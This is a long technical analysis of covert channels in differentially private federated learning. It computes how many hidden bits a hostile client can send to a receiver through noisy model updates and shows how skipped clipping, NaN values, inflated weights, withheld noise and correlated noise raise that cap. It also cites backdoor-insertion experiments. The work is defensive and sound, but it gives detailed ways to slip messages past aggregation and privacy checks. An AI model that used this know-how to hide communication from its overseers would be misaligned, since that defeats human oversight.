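Suppose the sender has chosen all 256 examples in a batch, the noise multiplier is $z=1$, and the model has $d=10^6$ parameters. If all the clipped gradients point the same way, the noiseless sum has length $256K$, while the noise stays at $K$ per coordinate. The capacity formula for Gaussian noise then gives

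$$\frac d2\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{B^2}{dz^2}\right)=500{,}000\times\log_2(1.0655)\approx 45{,}800\ \text{bits}$$

for one training step. A sender who chose only one of the 256 examples could convey at most 0.72 bits. The cap grows by a factor of more than 60,000, not 256, because the signal's power increases with the square of its length.

Whether a sender can get close to 45,800 bits depends on the model. In a linear model trained on squared error, an example's gradient points along its input or directly away from it, so the sender can produce any direction by choosing the input and then submit 256 copies. A deep network may restrict which gradients a legitimate-looking example can produce. That would lower the real capacity, but the restriction would come from the architecture and any checks on the data, not from the DP guarantee.

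Random sampling can make the reported $\varepsilon$ look far more reassuring. Suppose the client holds 25,600 examples and each has a 1% chance of entering a given step. An observer doesn't know whether a particular example was included, so by a standard theorem the designer can claim a smaller $\varepsilon$ for it, $\ln(1+0.01(e^{\varepsilon}-1))$. For one release at $z=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, sampling reduces $\varepsilon$ from 4.4 to about 0.59 and $\delta$ to $10^{-7}$. But if all 25,600 examples are copies of the one the sender wants, it makes no difference which of them are sampled, and the step can still convey about 45,800 bits.

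### When the sender writes the update itself

In all these cases, the clipping and noise were applied as specified. In federated learning, however, a program on the client's own machine does both. A sender who controls that machine can skip them and submit any list of numbers in the right format. Even a client with no covert purpose might skip clipping, because it requires a separate gradient for every example. According to Capano and colleagues, a naive implementation can make a federated client's gradient computation up to ten times slower, although better implementations avoid most of this slowdown.

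Without noise or clipping, only the file's size limits how much information the sender can put in an update. *Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Kerkouche, Ács and Castelluccia, 2020) puts a typical update at 32 bits per parameter. An update with a million parameters is therefore 32 million bits, or 4 megabytes, and anyone who sees the file can read all of it.

| What the sender controls (one million parameters, $z=1$) | Most it can convey in one release |
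|---|---|
| One example in the batch | 0.72 bits |
| All 256 examples in the batch | 45,800 bits |
| The whole update | 32,000,000 bits |

A stricter update format reduces the number of bits a sender can transmit. To save bandwidth, Kerkouche and colleagues have each client send only the sign of every number in its update. This makes the file 32 times smaller, but a sender could still fit a million bits into it.

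A receiver who sees only the sum of many clients' updates has a harder task, but summation alone guarantees little. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024) investigated whether other clients' updates could serve as the noise in a DP guarantee. In their counterexample, three clients' updates are zero in the last quarter of the parameters and a fourth client's update is not, so whatever the fourth client puts there appears unchanged in the total. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the conditions for DP without added noise almost never hold in practice, particularly in deep learning.

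If the honest clients add their own noise, it ends up in the sum. But the sender can overcome that noise by writing larger numbers, unless someone else clips the sender's update.

### Noise drawn by the sender

If the operators keep the clients' software as it is and require each client to add noise, they have to trust the client to draw that noise at random. *Trust but Verify* (2021), a paper about data that transport companies share with public authorities, explains why this is a problem. Any DP mechanism is a function of the data and a string of random bits, and the proof requires those bits to be uniformly random. A company that would benefit from different bits cannot be relied on to draw them that way. The authority can't pick the bits either, because with Laplace noise, for example, it could then work out the exact answer.

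Noise cannot be relied on to limit a covert channel if the receiver or the sender picks it. A receiver who picks the noise can subtract it, and a sender who picks it can set it to zero or choose values that encode part of the message but look like ordinary noise to anyone without the key. Whichever of them picks it, the update may pass every statistical test for Gaussian noise even though the channel between them is noiseless.

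In *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, Biswas and Cormode (2022) analyse a related abuse by the party that publishes the statistics. In their example, a server counts votes for pizza toppings under differential privacy. It can shift the totals towards its favourite and blame the discrepancy on the noise. Publishing the noise would expose the fraud but also undo the privacy, so the server has what Biswas and Cormode call a "perfect alibi". Their remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server show cryptographically that it drew the noise correctly without revealing the noise. They also prove that no such scheme can withstand both a server and a verifier with unlimited computing power. The caps on hidden bits hold even against a receiver with unlimited computing power, but they may lose some of that strength when the evidence for the noise is cryptographic.

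*VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) considers several servers that add noise jointly. A dishonest server may draw from the wrong distribution, or several may coordinate their draws so that each looks correct by itself. Sun and He note that checking the noise is especially difficult because the privacy requirement rules out a full inspection. They add that someone who tampers with a DP software library can weaken its guarantee in a way that no outside party can detect. Proving that the noise is correct has also been slow. They report that an earlier scheme took more than 30 minutes to protect a single number at $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$ and $\delta=10^{-10}$, and that their own is at least 50 times faster.

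Even when the proof is valid, a sender who learns the noise before choosing the update can make small corrections so that the noisy total is a value the receiver will recognize. The noise still has the right distribution, but it doesn't obscure the message. It limits the sender only if someone else draws it and the sender commits to an update before learning the noise.

Capano and colleagues call noise "oblivious" if the parties who receive the output do not know it. Noise that several servers generate together under encryption is automatically oblivious. If each client draws a share of the noise instead, the system needs additional cryptography to stop corrupted clients from removing their shares. Having clients draw the noise is more common among the 22 systems Capano and colleagues surveyed, because drawing noise locally adds little overhead.

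### What recent federated systems guarantee

Record-level protection and client-side noise tend to go together. *Cross-silo Federated Learning with Record-level Personalized Differential Privacy* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a client-level design that adds noise to the combined updates and a record-level design in which each client adds noise to its own gradients. The record-level design suits clients that do not trust the server. Only 27% of the 22 systems in Capano and colleagues' survey protect everything a user contributes.

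*Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel, October 2026) shows how both failures would look in a specific system. The system trains a model to diagnose faults in industrial equipment. The clients are the sites that operate the equipment, and the manufacturer runs the server. Each client fits its local model, draws Gaussian noise, adds it and sends the result. Hernandez and colleagues size the noise for a change in one sample and say explicitly that they want to protect individual records, not hide whether a site takes part. They consider two adversaries, an eavesdropper and an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can.

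In their pump experiment, four sites hold 400 samples each, and the model has 52 parameters. The weakest privacy setting they test is $\varepsilon=0.2$ per round. With $\delta=10^{-5}$, the noise in each parameter is then about 25 times as large as the biggest change that replacing one sample can cause. At this same published $\varepsilon$, the number of bits a sender can convey depends on how much of the update it controls. By the Gaussian formula, a sender who wrote one sample could convey at most 0.0003 bits in the first round. One who chose all 400 samples and then ran the algorithm faithfully could convey up to 30 bits. A site that ignored the algorithm and wrote the 52 parameters itself, as 32-bit numbers, could send 1,664 bits.

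*PAC-DP* (2026), a method for choosing clipping norms, offers "record-level local DP", a term that can mislead an operator. Ordinary local DP would limit a sender who controls the entire input, but *PAC-DP* counts two inputs as neighbours only if the batches behind them differ in exactly one record. "Local" refers to where the noise is added, and the cap for a single sender covers only one record. *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (October 2026) also uses record-level neighbours, and its adversary is again an honest-but-curious server.

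Some threat models assume there is no covert sender. Zhang and colleagues assume that users compute their updates from their own data as instructed and never send incorrect ones. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes that the server is fully trustworthy and most clients are harmless. The remaining clients are curious about other participants' data, but they are not trying to smuggle anything out. Most of the systems that Capano and colleagues surveyed also assume that all parties follow the protocol, mainly because protecting against parties who do not would make the system slower.

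These assumptions are reasonable for the problem such systems address. *Federated f-Differential Privacy* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of hospitals in different countries that jointly train a model to predict COVID-19 outcomes. A hospital's participation doesn't need to be secret, but every patient's record has to stay private. Protecting a hospital's entire contribution would require more noise and make the model less accurate. Kerkouche and colleagues describe banks that share a credit model. A bank must keep each customer's finances private and might also want to hide its customers' average income, which would require client-level DP.

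The privacy proofs behind these systems still hold when a sender exploits either failure. Each proof shows that if a client clips its gradients and adds noise of a given size, then replacing one record changes the distribution of the output by no more than a stated amount. That guarantee does not cover a sender who chooses 10,000 records at once, or an update produced by a different algorithm.

An honest hospital's patients usually stay protected even if another hospital cheats, because their own hospital has added enough noise to protect them. The exception is a design in which each client adds only part of the noise that the guarantee requires. Capano and colleagues note that colluding parties can then subtract their shares of the noise from the total, which weakens everyone else's protection. Designers can compensate by having every client add more noise, but this reduces accuracy. The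 cheating hospital's own patients were never protected from it, since it already holds their records.

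## When does client-level DP bound the sender?

Client-level DP protects a client's whole update as one unit, so the single-sender caps apply even to a sender who fabricates its entire update. At $z=1$, the sender can convey at most 0.72 bits per release, however many parameters it writes. But the cap depends on who carries out each step, and some well-known algorithms leave some of those steps to the client.

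### Why an invented update makes no difference

Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, rely on a trusted curator who clips the updates of a random subset of clients, adds noise to their sum and divides the result by the number of clients.

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, developed a similar algorithm, DP-FedAvg, for next-word prediction on phone keyboards. One person may type thousands of words, including the same sensitive phrase several times, so protecting single examples would not be enough. McMahan and colleagues considered deriving client-level protection from record-level protection by group privacy, but $\varepsilon$ would have been too large, so they clipped and added noise per client instead.

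The proof depends on a lemma about a weighted average of updates. Suppose every client's weighted update has length at most $S$. If the algorithm selects each client with probability $q$ and all clients together have weight $W$, then adding one client changes the average by at most $S/(qW)$. The noise in the average has standard deviation $z$ times that amount. Multiplying both by $qW$ gives a change of at most $S$ and noise with standard deviation $zS$, as in the federated round described at the start.

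The lemma assumes only a bound on the length of the added client's update, so the update may come from honest training or from a codebook that the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. Clipping limits the length of any submitted update to at most $S$, so the cap of $1/(2z^2)$ nats for Gaussian noise applies. The cap holds even if the sender knows every honest update when it chooses its own, as long as it does not know the noise.

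The formal definition is a little narrower than the lemma. McMahan and colleagues call two data sets adjacent if one contains all of a user's examples and the other contains none. A hostile client can submit a vector that no set of examples would have produced, which the lemma covers but a strict reading of the definition does not. An operator should therefore check that the proof allows the client's contribution to be any vector within the length limit.

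### The aggregator has to do its own clipping

In McMahan and colleagues' pseudocode, each user's device runs the clipping step, and the main loop receives updates marked as already clipped. This is harmless if one operator runs all the code in a data centre, which they also envisage. But a sender who controls the device can delete the step. An update 1,000 times the permitted length would raise the cap for a million-parameter model at $z=1$ from 0.72 bits to 500,000 bits.

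The remedy costs honest clients nothing, because the aggregator can repeat the step without changing an update that is already clipped.

Geyer and colleagues let the curator clip, but in their pseudocode each client sends both its update and the update's length, and the curator uses the reported length to decide how much to scale the update down. A client that reports a length of zero avoids scaling. Since the curator has the update, it can calculate the length itself.

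The aggregator also needs to reject anything that isn't an ordinary number. Floating-point arithmetic has a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as 0/0. If one coordinate of an update is NaN, so is the computed length, and in Python the scaling factor `min(1, S/length)` is then 1, so the update isn't clipped. Every coordinate the sender sets to NaN is also NaN in the sum, whatever noise the aggregator adds, so the pattern of NaNs alone could convey up to a million bits.

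The sender should have no influence on $S$ either, and fixing $S$ ensures this. Geyer and colleagues instead set $S$ in each round to the median length of the clients' updates, without adding noise to the median. They concede that this strictly speaking violates privacy but consider the leak small. For a covert channel, the leak may be larger than the cap. The noise has standard deviation $zS$ in every coordinate, so a receiver who knows the honest updates can use a million noisy coordinates to estimate $S$ to within about 0.07%. Suppose the sender's update has the median length, and the next shorter and next longer honest updates differ in length by 10%. The sender can then place $S$ anywhere between those two lengths, which conveys about 5 bits.

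Some designs clip each layer of the network separately. McMahan and colleagues show that the limit for the whole update is then $S=\sqrt{\sum_j S_j^2}$, where $S_j$ is the limit for layer $j$. If ten layers have equal limits and a supplier quotes the noise multiplier relative to one layer's limit, the true cap is ten times the cap calculated from the quoted figure.

### Weights and selection

Federated systems often give clients with more data more weight in the average. Kerkouche and colleagues left such weights out of their scheme because a malicious client could report a fabricated data size to scale up its update. Suppose 100 clients have 600 examples each, and the noise is calibrated for a client with 1% of the total weight. If one of them claims 60,000 examples, its weight rises to about 50%. In a million-parameter model at $z=1$, this raises the client's cap from 0.72 bits to about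 1,800 bits.

DP-FedAvg prevents this by setting a client's weight to its number of examples divided by a fixed cap, up to a maximum of 1. A client that overstates its number of examples still can't get a weight above 1, and the noise is large enough for a client with that weight.

DP-FedAvg can divide the weighted sum of client updates by the fixed number $qW$ or by the total weight of the selected clients. In the second case, a client affects both the sum and the divisor. McMahan and colleagues impose a minimum divisor, $qW_{\min}$, and prove that one client can then change the average by at most $2S/(qW_{\min})$. They scale the noise to this bound, so the cap still holds.

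Random selection makes the reported $\varepsilon$ much smaller, but the smaller value may not apply to a covert sender. McMahan and colleagues list $\varepsilon=1.17$ for one round in which about 1,000 of a million users are selected, at $z=1$ and $\delta\approx2.5\times10^{-7}$. That calculation assumes the observer doesn't know who was selected. The sender knows when it has been selected, and a receiver who can watch network traffic may know too. For a client known to be in the round, $\varepsilon$ is about 5.2 at the same $\delta$. The cap of $0.72/z^2$ bits holds even when the selection is known.

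### Who adds the noise, and who can read the update

*PRECAD* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2021) compares four arrangements for adding noise. The third column of the table below gives the total noise each needs for the same privacy guarantee with 100 clients, relative to a trusted aggregator. The other columns concern a covert sender.

| Who adds the noise | Who can read a hostile client's raw update | Total noise | What a cap on the sender requires |
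|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted aggregator | The aggregator | 1 | The aggregator clips, and the receiver sees only its output |
| Each client, to its own update | The aggregator | 10 | Noise from other clients and a length check before noise |
| All clients, in shares, under secure aggregation | Nobody | 1.4 if at least 50 are honest | Enough honest shares and a length check before noise |
| Two servers that do not collude | Neither server alone | 1 or 1.4 | Both servers check the length, and at least one adds noise |

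With a trusted aggregator, the cap applies only to a receiver who sees nothing but the released model. It doesn't cover someone who can read the aggregator's memory or logs, because the update arrives there intact. This arrangement therefore gives no cap if the receiver might work for the aggregator's operator.

When each client is supposed to add noise to its own update, a hostile client can leave its noise out. Gu and colleagues point out that the honest clients' noise can then make the attack stronger, because it makes the honest updates less effective without affecting the attacker's.

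Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. *Federated Learning with Sparsified Model Perturbation* (Hu, Guo and Gong, 2022) describes the usual method, in which clients generate random masks that sum to zero and each client adds its mask to its update in modular arithmetic. A masked update looks like random numbers, but the masks cancel in the sum. In the paper's version of DP-FedAvg, each of $r$ selected clients clips its update and adds Gaussian noise with variance $z^2S^2/r$, so the sum contains noise of variance $z^2S^2$.

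Hu and colleagues assume that everyone follows the protocol, though some parties may be curious about others' data. A hostile client can skip both the clipping and the noise. Encryption prevents the server from seeing the client's update, so the server cannot be the receiver, but it also cannot enforce the length limit by clipping the update.

The receiver must also see nothing except the noisy sum. To save bandwidth, Hu and colleagues' scheme sends only some coordinates of an update and adds noise only to those. In such a design, someone other than the sender must choose the coordinates. If a client could choose 10,000 out of a million and the receiver could see which, the choice alone would convey about 81,000 noise-free bits.

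### When clients withhold their noise

Suppose that a separate check limits every update to length $S$, and that $k$ of $n$ clients withhold their shares of the noise. The variance of the noise in the sum falls from $z^2S^2$ to $\frac{n-k}{n}z^2S^2$, so the cap for a single sender in a large model becomes

$$\frac{0.72}{z^2}\cdot\frac{n}{n-k}\ \text{bits}.$$

A client that adds its noise but tells the receiver the values counts as withholding it, because the receiver can subtract them. The sender can always withhold its own share, so $k$ is at least 1 in practice. For 100 clients at $z=1$:

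| Clients withholding noise | Capacity at most | One-byte message decoded correctly at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 bits | 4.8% |
| 1 | 0.73 bits | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.80 bits | 5.4% |
| 50 | 1.4 bits | 10.6% |
| 90 | 7.2 bits | 69% |
| 99 | 72 bits | over 99.9% |

The cap rises slowly until most clients cooperate with the sender. A designer who expects at least $\tau$ honest clients can have every client add noise with variance $z^2S^2/\tau$ instead of $z^2S^2/n$. The total noise variance is then at least $z^2S^2$, even if all the other clients withhold their noise. Gu and colleagues object that the right $\tau$ is hard to know in a real system. If the designer can rely on only one client, every client must add the full noise, and the sum is as noisy as in the second row of the comparison.

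The noise makes it harder for an operator to notice a client that behaves oddly. Kerkouche and colleagues, whose clients also add noise in shares under encryption, found that their sign-based scheme was more vulnerable to malicious updates with DP noise than without it, because the noise hides the attack.

### Proving the length of a hidden update

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) lets a single server enforce a length limit on each client's update under secure aggregation. Each client sends cryptographic commitments to the numbers in its update, which fix the numbers without revealing them. The commitments can be added together without being opened, so they fit the masking scheme. The client also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden numbers satisfy the limit, and the server rejects the update if the proof fails. The proofs grow only logarithmically with the number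 of values they cover, which makes the method usable for large models.

RoFL can limit either the length of the update vector or the size of its largest coordinate. The coordinate limit restricts a covert sender much less, because an update with a million parameters can still have length $1{,}000\,b$ when no coordinate may exceed $b$. The designer would have to scale the noise to that length.

Lycklama and colleagues wanted to stop backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into the shared model. In their experiments, one malicious client among the 30 or 40 selected could install a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 in a digit classifier or by 100 in an image classifier. Length limits of 4.0 and 5.0 stopped this, even when the attacker adapted to them in three ways. The digit classifier needed a limit of 1.0 against an attacker who took part in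 every round.

Length limits worked less well when the backdoor affected only rare inputs, such as pictures of one airline's planes. Models need to memorize some rare cases to be accurate, and when a model memorizes a false one, honest clients seldom send updates that would correct it. A covert sender could exploit the same weakness by agreeing with the receiver on inputs that hardly anyone else uses.

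Limiting the length of an update without adding noise does little to reduce the number of bits it can hide. Suppose the limit is $S=1$ and clients round each coordinate to a multiple of $2^{-16}$. A ball of radius 1 in a million dimensions still contains about $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ different updates, so a receiver who can subtract the honest clients' updates could read about 8 million bits.

When noise comes from the clients, it also matters which vector the proof covers. In a million-parameter model with 100 clients and $z=1$, one client's share of the noise has a length of about $100S$, far more than the update itself. If the proof covers the update after noise, the limit has to be at least $100S$ or honest clients would fail. A hostile client can then leave out the noise and use the whole length for its message. By the Gaussian formula, its cap is

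$$500{,}000\times\log_2\!\left(1+\tfrac1{99}\right)\approx7{,}250\ \text{bits},$$

about 10,000 times the cap with a limit of $S$ on the update before noise. The result is the same if each client adds the full noise instead of a share, because the permitted length and the honest clients' noise grow by the same factor. The proof must therefore show that the client's vector is no longer than $S$ before the client adds noise. The simplest solution is to have someone else add the noise afterwards.

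### PRECAD's two servers

PRECAD does this with two honest-but-curious servers that do not collude. Its main aim is record-level DP for institutions such as hospitals, but Gu and colleagues also consider malicious clients who control both their data and what they submit.

Each client clips twice. It scales every record's gradient to length at most $R$, adds the gradients, and then scales the sum to length at most $C$. It splits each number in the result into two shares that add up to the number in modular arithmetic, and sends one share to each server. Modulo 101, for instance, the number 30 might become 77 and 54. Each share alone is uniformly random, so a server can't learn anything about the number from its own share.

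To check the length, the servers use a random vector $a$ and its squared length $r$, both split into shares in advance. They reveal $b=x-a$, where $x$ is the client's update. Since neither server knows $a$, this looks random too. The squared length of the update is

$$\lVert x\rVert^2=r+2\,b\cdot a+\lVert b\rVert^2,$$

and the servers can compute their shares of the right-hand side separately. A further protocol compares the total with $C^2$ and reveals only whether the update passes. Each server then adds up its shares of the accepted updates, adds its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma R$, and sends the result to the other. Together they obtain the noisy sum.

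The check uses modular arithmetic, so it is valid only if the squared length cannot wrap around. For example, the vector $(10,1)$ has a squared length of 101, which equals 0 modulo 101. A hostile client could exploit this with much larger numbers unless the servers also check the range of every coordinate. RoFL builds its length limits from range proofs of this kind.

Gu and colleagues note that a malicious client can skip the record-level clipping, so the system does not guarantee record-level privacy for that client. The servers reject any update that exceeds the client-level limit, so client-level DP holds for every client, including malicious ones.

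However, the noise is calibrated to a single record. With two noise terms of standard deviation $\sigma R$ and a client-level limit of $C$, the client-level noise multiplier is $\sqrt2\,\sigma R/C$. Suppose $C=30R$, enough for a client that uses 30 records in a round, which is the average in Gu and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits. At $\sigma=1$ the multiplier is then 0.047, and a hostile client could convey up to about 325 bits per release. If one of the servers is the receiver, it can subtract its own noise, which doubles the bound to about 650 bits. The bound also doubles for an outside receiver if one server fails to add noise. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that protection against malicious clients is weaker in that case.

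There is also a small leak that the noise does not cover. The servers divide the noisy sum by the amount of data that the accepted clients used, so a sender can change the divisor by deliberately getting its update rejected. With ten equally large clients, the divisor changes by about a tenth, and the noise level in the new model changes in proportion. A receiver who knows how many clients the servers selected can measure this change across thousands of parameters, which lets the sender transmit one bit. Dividing by a fixed number, as DP-FedAvg can, would prevent this.

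### What PRECAD's robustness result says about messages

Gu and colleagues use client-level DP to limit how much malicious clients can damage the model. Take any test example and a loss between 0 and $B$. Let $L$ be the expected loss without the attackers and $L'$ the expected loss with them. Their Theorem 2 states that for every $\varepsilon\ge0$,

$$e^{-\varepsilon}\big(L-B\,\delta(\varepsilon)\big)\le L'\le e^{\varepsilon}L+B\,\delta(\varepsilon),$$

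where $\delta(\varepsilon)$ is the client-level privacy curve, adjusted for the number of malicious clients. The theorem does not depend on how the attackers construct their updates.

The same inequality bounds how reliably a sender can raise a covert alarm. Let the "loss" be 1 if the receiver reads the model as an alarm and 0 otherwise. Then $L$ is the false-alarm rate when the sender is absent, and $L'$ is the rate at which the receiver detects an alarm the sender raises. For one release with a client-level noise multiplier of 1, a receiver with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect a real alarm at most 26% of the time.

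The theorem's bound is much weaker over a whole training run. Gu and colleagues' experiments ran for 5,000 rounds, with a 10% chance of selection in each. Even with a client-level multiplier of 1, the bound would allow one attacker to raise an expected loss of 0.05 almost to the maximum. The theorem therefore does not explain the robustness they observed in these experiments.

They trained image classifiers on two standard data sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with 100 clients. Without DP, or with noise added by the clients, four malicious clients on MNIST or one on CIFAR-10 raised the success rate of a backdoor from 0% to more than 80%. With PRECAD and $C=20$, the success rate on MNIST was 0% with five malicious clients and below 50% with ten, while accuracy on the main task fell by about 1 percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was below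 30% with three malicious clients at the strongest privacy setting, a record-level $\varepsilon$ of 2.4. A training round with PRECAD took about seven times as long as one with client-side noise.

These 2021 results show that clipping and noise applied outside the client can stop an attack that client-side noise does not. The results are weaker evidence about hidden messages, because a backdoor has to change the model's answers reliably, while a receiver with a shared key can look for a faint pattern across all the parameters.

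### A guarantee for honest clients only

Some recent definitions of client-level DP take hostile clients into account without limiting what they can transmit. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) studies training with a trusted server when some clients are Byzantine, meaning they may send anything and coordinate with each other. Its definition calls two inputs neighbours if they differ in the data of exactly one honest client, and requires the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ inequality to hold for every strategy the Byzantine clients might follow.

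The definition protects an honest hospital's data even if other participants collude and adapt their updates to everything the server has published. But the Byzantine strategy is the same on both sides of the inequality. A hostile sender's message is part of that strategy, so changing the message changes the strategy, and the definition does not compare outputs under different strategies.

An algorithm can therefore satisfy the definition and still publish a hostile client's whole message. Suppose honest clients always clip their updates to length $C$. The server adds the right amount of noise to the sum of all updates within that limit and publishes any longer update unchanged. Honest clients never send longer updates, so they all have the protection that the definition requires. A hostile client can get its update published in full by exceeding the limit.

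The server in Xiang and colleagues' own algorithm doesn't check the length of incoming updates, but it does use a trimmed mean. If up to $f$ of $n$ clients may be Byzantine, the server discards the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. A sender who switches from an extremely low value to an extremely high one can only change which of the other clients' values remain. One value near the bottom drops out of the average and one near the top enters, so the average changes by the gap between them, divided by $n-2f$.

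This limits a sender acting alone, although the privacy theorem does not say so. Take $n=1{,}000$ and $f=250$, as in Xiang and colleagues' experiments, and suppose that everyone else is honest. For the gap in a coordinate to be wide, at least 250 honest clients must have values as high as its upper end, or 250 must have values as low as its lower end. The honest clients' length limit restricts how often that can happen. Adding up the squared gaps over all coordinates shows that the sender can move the trimmed mean by at most

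$$\frac{C}{n-2f}\sqrt{\frac{2(n-1)}{f}}\approx0.0057\,C.$$

Under Xiang and colleagues' bound, replacing one honest client's update can cause a change of at most $0.0045\,C$, and the noise is sized for that change. The algorithm also blends each update with the previous round's result, which shrinks both figures equally. Since the cap on bits grows with the square of the distance, a lone hostile sender's cap is at most 1.6 times that of an honest client. This limit no longer holds if other Byzantine clients fill the discarded places with extreme values, because a single honest outlier can then widen the gap.

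## How does the bound grow over many rounds and many cooperating senders?

At $z=1$, a client can convey at most 0.72 bits in one release of a large model. But training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, and the client may have accomplices. The caps for separate rounds add up. Accomplices are a bigger problem, because with Gaussian noise the cap can grow with the square of the number of senders.

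### Adding up the rounds

Let $W$ be the hidden message and $Y_1,\dots,Y_T$ the releases. The chain rule of mutual information splits the total leak into one term per round:

$$I(W;Y_1,\dots,Y_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(W;Y_t\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{t-1}).$$

The term for round $t$ is the extra information that $Y_t$ gives a receiver who already has all the earlier releases. The sender has also seen those releases and can adapt its next update to them. But for any given history, round $t$ is a single release in which the sender turns its message into an update and the aggregator adds fresh noise. The cap for a single release therefore applies to every term. Cuff and Yu state in their Corollary 3 that if every release stays within its own limit given the earlier ones, the whole sequence stays within the sum of the limits.

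At $z=1$, a client that takes part in 10 rounds can convey at most about 7.2 bits, and one that takes part in 1,000 rounds can convey at most about 721. Reliably sending a 128-bit encryption key would take roughly 178 rounds or more. Rounds without the client add nothing to this limit. Honest clients' later updates may repeat traces of the message, because they train from a shared model that contains them, but the receiver already has the release those traces came from.

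Decoding success also rises with the number of rounds. Sarwate and colleagues point out that the log-ratio of probabilities for a series of releases is the sum of the log-ratios for each release. With Gaussian noise, each term is normally distributed and so is the sum, so $T$ rounds at noise multiplier $z$ are equivalent to one round at $z/\sqrt T$. At $z=1$, ten rounds raise the cap for a one-byte message from 4.8% to 69%, and for a yes-or-no message from 84.1% to 99.9%.

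Publishing only the final model hardly lowers the cap. Suppose that model is the plain sum of all the noisy rounds, and the receiver can subtract the honest updates. A sender who submits the same update every round makes the signal $T$ times as large, while the noise grows only by a factor of $\sqrt T$. For a large model the cap is then $T/(2z^2)$ nats, the same as for a receiver who sees every round.

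The noise level can vary between rounds. Duchi and Rogers allow the privacy level in each round to depend on everything released before, and the cap becomes the expected total over the run. An operator may not want to rely on an expected value if the sender can influence when the noise drops. The aggregator can instead keep a running total for each client and exclude the client when the total reaches a fixed budget. With a budget of 100 bits at $z=1$, that happens after 138 rounds.

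### The noise has to be fresh

Cuff and Yu give an example in which the sum fails. The mechanism first releases a message encrypted with a one-time pad, which is the message plus a random number in modular arithmetic, and then releases the random number. Either release alone conveys nothing about the message, but the two together reveal it completely.

An aggregator would make the same mistake if it restarted its random number generator from the same seed every round. The receiver could subtract one release from the next, and the noise would cancel. If a sender submitted zeros in the first round and its message in the second, the receiver would recover the message exactly.

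Some designs deliberately correlate the noise across rounds. In *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) propose DP-FTRL, an algorithm that treats the rounds as the leaves of a binary tree. The aggregator adds separate noise to the sum at every node and computes the running total from a few nodes, so the total contains much less noise than if every round contributed its own.

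The cap then grows faster than the number of rounds a client takes part in. In a tree of eight rounds, a client that takes part once affects four nodes: its own round, a pair, a group of four and the total. At $z=1$, its cap is $4\times0.72\approx2.9$ bits. A client that takes part in all eight rounds can shift eight nodes by $S$, four by $2S$, two by $4S$ and one by $8S$. The squares of these shifts add up to $120S^2$, so the cap is 87 bits, 30 times as high. With independent noise, it would be only eight times as high.

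It is easy to overlook a user who contributes to several leaves and more than once to the same higher node. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues had to correct the conference version of their paper because one of its proofs did not allow for such a user.

### A thousand small releases

The simplest way to count repeated releases under pure DP is to add up the values of $\varepsilon$. For 1,000 releases at $\varepsilon=0.1$ under replacement, that gives $\varepsilon=100$, and hence a cap of 100 nats, or 144 bits. The chain rule allows a much lower total, because it adds up the exact caps instead. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the exact cap is 0.00125 nats per release, so 1,000 releases can convey at most 1.25 nats, or 1.8 bits. (For an $\varepsilon$ quoted under add-or-remove, the total is 5 nats, or 7.2 bits.)

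The figure of 100 is for the most revealing outcome. If the sender transmits the same bit 1,000 times by randomized response, the log-odds shift by 100 only when all 1,000 outputs agree. They all match the true bit with probability about $10^{-280}$. Normally about 525 outputs match it and 475 do not.

Tighter privacy accounting gives a figure in between. By Bun and Steinke's results, each release satisfies zCDP with $\rho=\varepsilon^2/2=0.005$. The values of $\rho$ add up to 5, which converts to $\varepsilon\approx20$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$. An operator who read this $\varepsilon$ as nats would still overestimate the leak by a factor of 16.

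A total of 1.8 bits can still do harm. The receiver can take a majority vote over the 1,000 outputs and decode the repeated bit correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a single release.

A positive $\delta$ also adds up over the rounds. At $\delta=10^{-5}$, an erasure channel has about a 1% chance of releasing the whole update at least once in 1,000 rounds.

### Does random selection lower the cap?

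In most federated systems, only some clients take part in each round. Suppose the server picks a client with probability $q$, independently in every round. If the receiver knows which rounds those are, the client's expected cap is multiplied by $q$, because the other rounds carry no information from the client. At $z=1$ and $q=1\%$, a client takes part in about 10 of 1,000 rounds, and its expected cap is 7.2 bits.

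The cap is much lower if the receiver does not know. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, analyse the output as a mixture: with probability $1-q$ the client's update is missing, and with probability $q$ it is there. Compared with the client's absence, the probability of any output changes in proportion to $q$, so the KL divergence, which behaves like a squared distance, shrinks in proportion to $q^2$. For small $q$ the cap per round is approximately

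$$\frac{q^2}{2}\left(e^{1/z^2}-1\right)\ \text{nats}.$$

When $z$ is large, $e^{1/z^2}-1$ is close to $1/z^2$, so the cap is about $q^2$ times the cap for a client that takes part every time. Mironov and colleagues prove a simple closed-form bound with the same dependence on $q^2$, but only for $z\ge4$ and $q<1/5$. The $q^2$ scaling fails when there is little noise, because a single update can then reveal that the client took part.

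| $z$ | Takes part in all 1,000 rounds | Selected with $q=1\%$, receiver knows when | Selected with $q=1\%$, receiver never learns when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 bits | 0.80 bits | 0.0085 bits |
| 1 | 721 bits | 7.2 bits | 0.12 bits |
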